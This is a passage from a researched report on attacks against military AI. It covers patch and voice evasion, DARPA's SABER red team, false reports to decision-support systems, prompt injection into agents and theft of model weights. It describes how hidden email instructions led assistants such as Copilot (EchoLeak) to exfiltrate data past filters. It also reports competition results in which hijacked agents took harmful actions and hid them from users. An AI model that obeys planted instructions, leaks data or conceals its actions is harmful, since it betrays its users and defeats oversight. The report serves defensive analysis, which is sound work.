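Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% significantly degraded the model's performance, though listeners could not hear the difference. The crude methods therefore took fewer resources and were mostly more effective. The comparison is skewed in their favor, however, because the Carlini-Wagner attack is designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. On transcription, it can succeed every time if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can alter the recording directly. The team used it to make the software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". When they played the altered recording into a microphone and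 sent it by radio, the added noise stopped the attack from working.

Voice attacks were already improving when the study appeared. A 2021 method called FAKEBOB needs only the model's answers to queries, and it succeeded in 70–100% of tests that played the audio through a loudspeaker. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

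The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The voice tests are the only direct measurement supporting the last claim. Camouflage and concealment fit the same reasoning because they also work against human analysts. The team left decoys for future work, so the study does not show how well false targets could overwhelm the people who review detections.

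Zhang and colleagues also expected most attacks to work only until defenders noticed them, since developers can quickly retrain a model against a known example. Noticing an attack may be harder, because a successful attack of this kind produces no detection, so nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

### Impractical or untested

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, began a programme on the same question in 2025. The programme's public summary, *SABER*, acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated these attacks "in operational settings". Researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's internals, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

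Zhang and colleagues at RAND thought there were no demonstrations because the attacks were too difficult to carry out. DARPA thought the military lacked the people, tools and test sites to attempt them properly, and so could not know the risk. Both may be right about different targets. RAND studied surveillance from a distance, where a patch fills only a few pixels. A robot truck may pass a patch on a roadside wall at five metres, well within the range at which RAND's patches had some effect.

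Two more recent policy studies treat the danger as serious but do not establish how likely an attack is to work. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe prepared for the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios and found that such attacks could favour the attacker and damage the credibility of British defence. The scenarios explore what would follow a successful attack, so they do not contradict the 2022 tests. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a joint project with the office of NATO's chief scientist, argues that military AI has no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, but that the consequences grow as forces depend on it more. That fits the RAND evidence fairly well, since static and reflectors are old methods of deception.

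### SABER's red team and its targets

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) presented prospective contractors with a plan to build a model red team that attacks military AI in realistic conditions. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the SABER programme's manager, wanted the team to combine physical tricks, mathematical attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. He said no previous work had combined all four.

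Bastian listed eight places to attack. The team could arrange a scene so that the model learns from misleading data, interfere with a sensor, corrupt the link from the sensor, or break into the database. The team could also alter the model, degrade the data it receives in use, query it to extract information, or place a patch or backdoor trigger in front of it. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

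Companies develop the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit alongside the companies. Separate "blue" teams supply and operate the vehicles under attack. The plan has two targets:

- **A ground vehicle** drives itself across rough terrain to a destination. Its sensors may include cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The red team tries to reduce its average speed.
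- **A small helicopter-type drone** carries out a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, so that jamming its radio link does not stop it. It has a camera and possibly a thermal sensor. The red team tries to make the mission fail.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives more detail on the rules. The red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. It has to consider several sensors at once and will experiment with how hard its attacks are to notice. Hacking counts only if it affects the AI, so just cutting the vehicle's communications does not count. The programme excludes language models and work on improving the vehicles' defences, though the red team will tell the blue teams what it finds.

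The 24-month schedule starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months on the ground vehicle, nine on the drone and two to write up the results. Each nine-month stage has four experiments of at least a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment mostly sets a baseline.

DARPA scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money needed for the attack, on a common scale. The θ (theta) values are weights that add up to one. The targets for the later experiments are increases in R of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline.

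Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 10 km/h, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the three weights are equal, R is 2. Slowing the vehicle to 4 km/h would lower P to 0.2 and raise R to 2.5, a 25% increase. Lowering C to 0.2 instead would also raise R to 2.5, but the vehicle would still drive at 10 km/h. It makes sense to give a higher score to attacks that need few resources, because an enemy is more likely to use them. But a rise in R alone is not enough to tell whether the attacks have become more damaging.

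Three contracts are public, worth about $12.6 million together. BAE Systems received $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million later that month (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks in the physical world and take part in field tests.

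DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results by early December 2026. If the 24 months began between the first contract and Kitware's announcement, the red team should have completed two or three experiments on the ground vehicle and none on the drone. The full results may never appear, because much of the programme is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. For now, SABER is evidence that the Pentagon considers the question open, and RAND's films of a Jeep are still the best public field data.

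### False reports, forged images and imitation signals

A recognition model processes sensor data from a scene, but a decision-support system also uses reports about the scene from people and other machines, and an enemy can supply some of those reports.

An enemy can feed false evidence to a decision-support system without breaking into any system. For example, a military might use a model to estimate whether an enemy brigade has arrived at a rail yard. The enemy could post false eyewitness reports of tanks from a dozen social media accounts, publish an AI-generated photograph of the yard, and send a truck there to transmit radio traffic like that of a brigade headquarters. The model would receive all of this through its normal feeds and work as its developers intended.

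The deception works best if the system treats the three items as independent. Suppose the odds that the brigade is there start at 1 to 4, and each item is four times as likely to appear if the brigade is there as if it is not. Three independent items would raise the odds to

(1 × 4 × 4 × 4) to 4 = 16 to 1,

or a probability of about 94%. If the system knew that all three came from one source, it should count them as one item at most. The odds would then be 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The enemy gains the difference by making one deception look like three confirmations.

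Probasco and Bresnick argue that more data makes a decision-support system both more useful and more exposed, and that AI now produces synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation in bulk. Armed forces still have good reasons to use public sources. In SC Media's *'The Flip'*, the retired US Air Force general Mary O'Brien recalled an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014. She learned which vehicle and intersection were involved, and saw early casualty estimates, on a Twitter feed before official channels reported anything.

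O'Brien now warns about the same openness. Security tools check whether someone has changed a file, but in her words, "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." She cited a count by Cyabra, a company she advises, of 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items posted online in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. The count does not show that any military system took in the material or that a commander acted on it.

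### The Chinese ship and the school in Minab

The near-boarding of a Chinese merchant ship in spring 2026 was an error, and no public account suggests that an enemy planted false information. The incident is still the most detailed public example of how a wrong answer from an AI system can trigger a military operation.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes an incident that CNN first reported in September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

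Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. Probasco and Bresnick write that the supposed cargo was going to Iran, but according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, CNN did not specify the destination. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

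The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a properly formatted report looked like finished intelligence, whereas a chatbot's answer on a screen might have prompted questions. An attacker could exploit the same process by planting a false cargo record where the chatbot would find it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no joint guidelines for catching them.

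A false record can also cause great harm without any AI error. In February 2026 an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, reports that a preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to outdated targeting data, which had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least ten years. Santoro argues that a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. This too was a mistake and not an attack, but it shows that a false entry can remain in a trusted database for years.

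Ordinary mistakes look so much like deception that a government may confuse the two. RAND Europe's study identifies this ambiguity as a source of miscalculation. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington might have suspected that someone had planted the cargo information, and Beijing might have doubted that a chatbot was to blame.

### When two sensors are better than one

RAND's main recommendation for resisting deception is to combine different kinds of sensor. A printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to radar. If an enemy can hide a vehicle from each of two sensors half the time, and the failures are independent, it hides from both only a quarter of the time:

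0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The gain shrinks when one trick works on both. Suppose that whenever the vehicle escapes the camera, it also escapes the radar 80% of the time. Then it escapes both in

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40,

or 40% of cases. If it always escapes them together, the second sensor adds nothing and the figure stays at 50%. Parking behind a hill can have this effect when the camera and radar are on the same aircraft. So can an intruder who alters the software that combines the two.

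The calculation also assumes that the system raises an alarm when either sensor detects something. That rule helps against hiding but makes decoys more effective. If a decoy fools each sensor independently half the time, it fools at least one of them 75% of the time, and each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the decoy's success to 25%, but a vehicle that evades each sensor half the time then escapes detection 75% of the time. A commander therefore has to decide whether false alarms or missed vehicles are worse.

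A majority vote among three sensors is more reliable than a single sensor only if each sensor is usually right. If an enemy fools each sensor 20% of the time, and the sensors fail independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If the enemy fools each one half the time, the majority is also wrong half the time.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a civilian accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. Investigators reported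 that a later version, which kept those positions, would have avoided the collision.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that a military system keep a continuous record of each object and match every new detection to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is. That way, a vehicle stays on the map when one sensor loses it for a few seconds. The equivalent for decision-support systems is to record the original source of each report, so that copies of one claim do not count as separate evidence. Independent sources also need to be interpreted independently. The report on the Chinese ship drew on both classified intercepts and public information, but a single chatbot had interpreted all of it.

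## Hidden instructions that hijack language models and agents

An enemy can plant a false cargo record to deceive an analyst. The same document can carry a prompt injection, an instruction meant for the language model that processes it.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the system has retrieved as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next from all of them. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too. Training can teach a model to give a user's request more weight than a sentence in an attachment, but both still arrive in the same sequence.

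Database programmers long ago solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. They send their own commands separately from the visitor's text, so the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such fix and may never get one. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using permissions they lack themselves. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

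His argument is compatible with a model ignoring nearly all planted instructions, and recent tests suggest that some models do, but nobody can prove that such a model will ignore the next planted instruction it reads.

### From an email to a changed record

Suppose a logistics officer has an agent that can read her email, search a supply database, edit its records and send messages. An enemy posing as a spare-parts supplier sends her a delivery notice that includes two sentences meant for the agent, written in white text on a white background. The mail scanner finds no malware and lets the notice through.

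Nothing happens for a week. Then the officer asks the agent which deliveries are late, and the retrieval system fetches the notice because it mentions deliveries. The model processes her question together with the planted sentences. If the attack works, the agent answers her question, looks up the fuel stocks of three units, sends them to the "supplier", and changes one delivery date in the database. The enemy isn't allowed to see fuel stocks, but the officer is, and the agent works with her permissions. The database's access controls therefore allow every step.

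The harm depends on the agent's tools. The agent could not have leaked the stocks if it had been unable to send messages. It could not have changed the date without permission to edit, though it could still have left a late delivery out of its answer. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow.

The damage spreads further when agents read each other's output. If the officer's agent copies the planted sentences into its summary, a planning agent may later receive them in what looks like a colleague's document. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes Morris II, an experimental worm that spread this way. A malicious email entered an assistant's retrieval database, and the assistant copied its instructions, along with sensitive information, into new emails. Planted text can also stay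 in a database and affect later sessions.

Hidden instructions can also arrive in software updates. In July 2025, an update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

### The Pentagon's plans for agents

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) launched seven "pace-setting projects", two of them specifically about agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work. Agent Network is for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A third project is meant to use GenAI.mil to bring commercial models to three million staff at all classification levels.

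The Pentagon's AI agents started on unclassified networks. In March, Emil Michael told Bloomberg Government that classified and top-secret networks would come later (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). Staff then built the first 100,000 agents with Google's Agent Designer in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). By mid-April, use had reached about 180,000 sessions a week.

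Agent Designer requires no programming skill, and users can share their agents with a team, so one person's careless choice of data sources can affect the whole team. For now the risk is probably modest. If GenAI.mil agents still cannot reach an email inbox, as an official complained to Vincent, an attacker has few ways to get text in or out.

Agent Network has wider access. Its agents continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon launched it in June with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The announcement does not name the networks, but such systems hold much classified data, so the agents presumably run on classified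 networks as well. An injection there could influence a decision without controlling a weapon, for example by making an agent leave out an option.

Congress may increase the number of agents. MeriTalk reported in June that the Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill calls for a department-wide system for deploying them.

The January memo also calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. Newer models often resist prompt injection better, but a month is a short time to test one with military documents and tools.

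### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can read a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data through it by sending the user a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The email read like ordinary business correspondence, so it got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. The planted text made Copilot put details from those files into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers and blocked images from unapproved websites, but the researchers found a link format it missed and routed the request through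 an approved Microsoft service.

EchoLeak only required the user to use Copilot normally. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, that required the user to click a link. Microsoft did not fix that flaw until July. It fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

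Another flaw from 2025, ShadowLeak, affected a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent find private messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security tools on the victim's network might not have recorded the theft. An armed force that uses a hosted model could miss a similar theft unless the supplier shares its records.

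No case of prompt injection in a defence network appears to be public as of early December 2026. ExecutiveGov's article on the manipulation of defence AI relies on experiments with civilian ChatGPT and Gemini. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because armed forces rarely disclose intrusions and an attacker can instruct the agent not to mention the planted instruction.

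### What the competitions measured

The largest recent test with published details was a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 commercial and open models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes.

Each participant saw an agent partway through a job and controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide that action from the user in its reply. In one of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

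Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often models took the harmful action, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model also hid it. The more robust models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts and hid it in roughly a quarter to a half of those cases. The action would harm a military victim whether or not it was hidden, though a visible action is easier to reverse.

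Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out first. But a few skilled participants achieved a disproportionate share of the successes, and a foreign intelligence service would employ people like them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that drew 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attacks through documents and other outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. The competition's rules and scoring differed from those used in 2026, so the drop to single digits that year does not measure progress. But the gap between the two routes suggests that restricting who may use a military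 chatbot protects the less vulnerable route, direct typing.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did much better in 2026. According to the company's figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark. But the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's models, so the lowest rates do not apply to most of its systems. It also has less information for comparing suppliers, because OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2 lacked comparable figures for repeated attacks, as VentureBeat noted.

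### Five hundred attempts

A low success rate protects a system only if the attacker makes few attempts. If one attempt in 100 works and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or more than 99%. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the next table compares the formula with measured results for three Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Schneier on Security.

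| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is fairly accurate for a few attempts but much too high for 100, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others. An attacker who keeps attacking the same agent on the same task may therefore never succeed.

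An attacker can get around this problem by sending one document to many agents. Anthropic points out that an email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it. If one in 1,000 of the Pentagon's 180,000 weekly agent sessions read a planted document, the attacker would get 180 attempts a week. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success would be about 84% each week. At 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5, it would be about 30% in one week and 97% over ten.

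Many failed attempts might alert the defenders, but attackers can practise on other models first. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on different models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on the most resistant publicly available model and then use the successful ones on a weaker model. The attacker still has to guess which tools and documents the military agent uses.

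### Training and filters

Training a model to resist planted instructions is the most convenient defence for users, because they don't have to change how they work. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. These figures compare whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of training or any loss of usefulness it caused. Resistance also depends on more than general ability. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

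The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the attacks could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%.

Safeguards outside the model can help as well. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as it browsed the web, giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

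Tests often overstate how well filters detect injected instructions in incoming text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that an AI model rewrites until they get through. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every attack in a fixed set but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. EchoLeak also got past Microsoft's filter through careful phrasing. A filter that learns the wording of known attacks will keep missing attacks that are phrased differently.

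A filter also does harm when it blocks legitimate documents. Military files would be especially hard to filter correctly because they are full of orders, checklists and manuals that tell the reader what to do. PIGuard's 28% does not account for legitimate documents blocked by mistake.

*AutoDojo* also found that attacks work considerably better when the user's request is vague. An agent told to "deal with my inbox" has to look for its instructions in the inbox, whereas one asked to list late deliveries has less reason to send a message. Writing precise requests is a simple precaution, but a busy staff officer may be using an agent to save that effort.

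### Limiting what an agent can do

Permission limits restrict the harm an injection can do if it succeeds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system outside the model that controls which tool calls the agent may make. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% across banking, messaging and office tasks. Attacks designed to beat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and an automated search might have found stronger ones.

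Under attack, the protected agent completed 20.8% of messaging tasks, down from 47.5% without protection, and 28.5% of office tasks, down from 56.3%. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The drop may be acceptable for messaging, where attacks had succeeded 58% of the time without protection. No attacks had succeeded on the office tasks even without protection, so the agent completed about half as many of them with no measurable gain in security. Permission limits therefore make most sense for agents that read text from outsiders and can do serious harm.

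A stricter design separates the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. In the logistics example, one model would read the supplier's email and return only a part number and a date in a fixed format. A second model, which never receives the email, would update the database. The planted sentences could not reach the second model, although the enemy could still supply a false date. The design works less well for summaries, which must carry free text from one part to the other.

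David C favours a related rule, under which an agent's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The agent could not look up fuel stocks while reading the supplier's email, so the theft would fail. But it also could not compare the supplier's notice with the stock records, which the officer might legitimately want it to do. David C cites design research at Google and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but gives no success rate for either approach.

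### Human approval

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September requires developers to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. The rule covers software code, so it would not apply to an agent that edits a supply record or sends an email. No one has published a figure for how many injections such reviews catch.

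Dziemian and colleagues give reasons to expect that people would miss many harmful actions: the agent's final reply may hide them, and its record of tool calls is usually too long for a user to check. Approval is more likely to work if the software shows the details of each action before it happens, such as the recipient and full text of an outgoing message. The officer would then have a good chance of noticing three units' fuel stocks in a note to a spare-parts supplier.

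If each of the 180,000 weekly sessions needed one 30-second approval, Pentagon staff would spend 1,500 working hours a week approving actions. That is little for a workforce of three million, but people who approve hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading them. Requiring approval only for messages to outsiders, deletions and changes to shared records would limit the number of requests.

### Documents that cross an air gap

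On an isolated network, the last step of EchoLeak would fail because the request for the image could not reach an outside server. An air gap therefore blocks the quickest way to steal information by injection. It also prevents the attacker from seeing any response and using it to adjust the planted documents.

Classified networks still take in outside documents, such as news reports, captured files, suppliers' manuals and messages from allies. A gateway that scans for malware will normally let a prompt injection through because it is only text. Once inside, the injection can make an agent alter a record, omit a warning from a summary or copy secret material into a folder that more people can open, where a spy with a low-level account could collect it. An agent might also put a classified figure into a document that staff later release to a less protected network.

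Isolation also slows repairs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had to do nothing, but an assistant running on an isolated network stays vulnerable until someone transfers the update to that network.

Traffic between networks is likely to grow. Under the January memo, the Pentagon's AI office must speed up "cross-domain data access", or access to data across networks with different levels of secrecy. The memo also creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Information normally moves more freely to more secret networks than to less secret ones, so an agent on a top-secret network may read web pages that anyone could have written. Under David C's rule, the agent would lose access to top-secret files while reading those pages, and an analyst would have to compare the two by hand.

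## Stealing military models and the secrets they hold

A hijacked agent leaks secrets a few facts at a time, but a spy with the right access can take far more at once. The spy can steal the model's weights, the secret data it was trained on, and the questions staff have asked it, or make an imitation of the model.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are stored in files that anyone with read access can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to gain access to them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists in security and AI, and found that attackers had already used most of these methods against other kinds of systems.

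A network intruder rarely starts with access to a model's weights. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the software's maker had released a fix. An intruder seeking a model would next look for an account that can read the weights, or for a copy left on a less protected server. RAND therefore advises developers to keep every copy on a few closely monitored machines. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on defending AI laboratories against states, said in a talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

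Size gives the largest models some protection, because their weights take up terabytes. Two terabytes would leave over a fast office connection, at 125 megabytes a second, in an afternoon:

2,000,000 MB ÷ 125 MB per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

If the server's hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, and defenders would have a fair chance of noticing. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate work. The limits would give almost no protection to the small recognition models that armed forces put on drones, since a 50-megabyte model could be copied out in 50 seconds. RAND wrote its advice for very large models that customers use online, so some of it does not apply on the battlefield.

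Insiders can steal a model without breaking in. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed on how to respond. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Insiders also include a customer's staff. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. An armed force that takes delivery of a commercial model adds its own administrators and contractors to the people who could leak it.

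An enemy can copy a model without breaking into a network if it captures the equipment that runs it. The Navy's mine-hunting drones carry their model on board, and some drones will not come back. Encrypting the stored weights helps only if the key is kept elsewhere, but a drone that works out of contact has to carry the key to start its model. The processor must also decrypt the weights to use them, and an enemy with a good laboratory can try to read them then. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, makes this harder. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it for data centres, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use. A navy should probably assume that the enemy will eventually obtain any model it puts on a drone.

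### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model gains its capability without paying to develop it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that the thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards, and Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the safety training from the weights themselves.

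A copy also lets an enemy prepare evasion attacks in private, with unlimited attempts and no trace on the victim's servers.

The data in a decision-support system may be more valuable to an enemy than the model weights. Most of what an enemy would want from Maven is in its data sources, and a stolen copy of a language model that runs inside it would contain none of today's radar tracks. Weights also go out of date. If a navy retrains its mine-hunting model every few days, a copy taken from a drone lost in March will be many versions old by June, although it will probably share many mistakes with the current version.

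### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access logs, login with a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
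| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

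The experts mostly agreed about what the two lowest levels require but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep any attacker out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues proposed a standard for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI data centres need their own rules, which developers can update and which slow their work as little as possible. Thiergart had earlier given examples of why ordinary government methods would not fit: security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not American citizens, and dividing information into small secret compartments would reduce productivity too much.

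RAND's requirements for SL5 include isolation and protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence, so a top-secret network already meets some of them. But the supplier's copy of the same model usually sits in a commercial data centre and serves paying customers over the internet, and a spy can target that copy instead. The exception is a version that the armed force has trained further on its own data, which exists only on the military side.

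### How well the suppliers protect their models

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta's (2026) summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. If the assessments are right, the companies can stop most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

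Thiergart's own informal estimate in May 2025 was that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Because the two estimates come from different people, comparing them cannot show how much security improved over the intervening 18 months. Neither estimate places any laboratory firmly at the level meant to stop ordinary state operations.

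The companies did not dispute the general problem. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic called for more investment in defending against state-backed attackers and for cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company also built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. That number is hard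 to interpret without severity ratings, since it could result from either a very thorough search or poor initial security.

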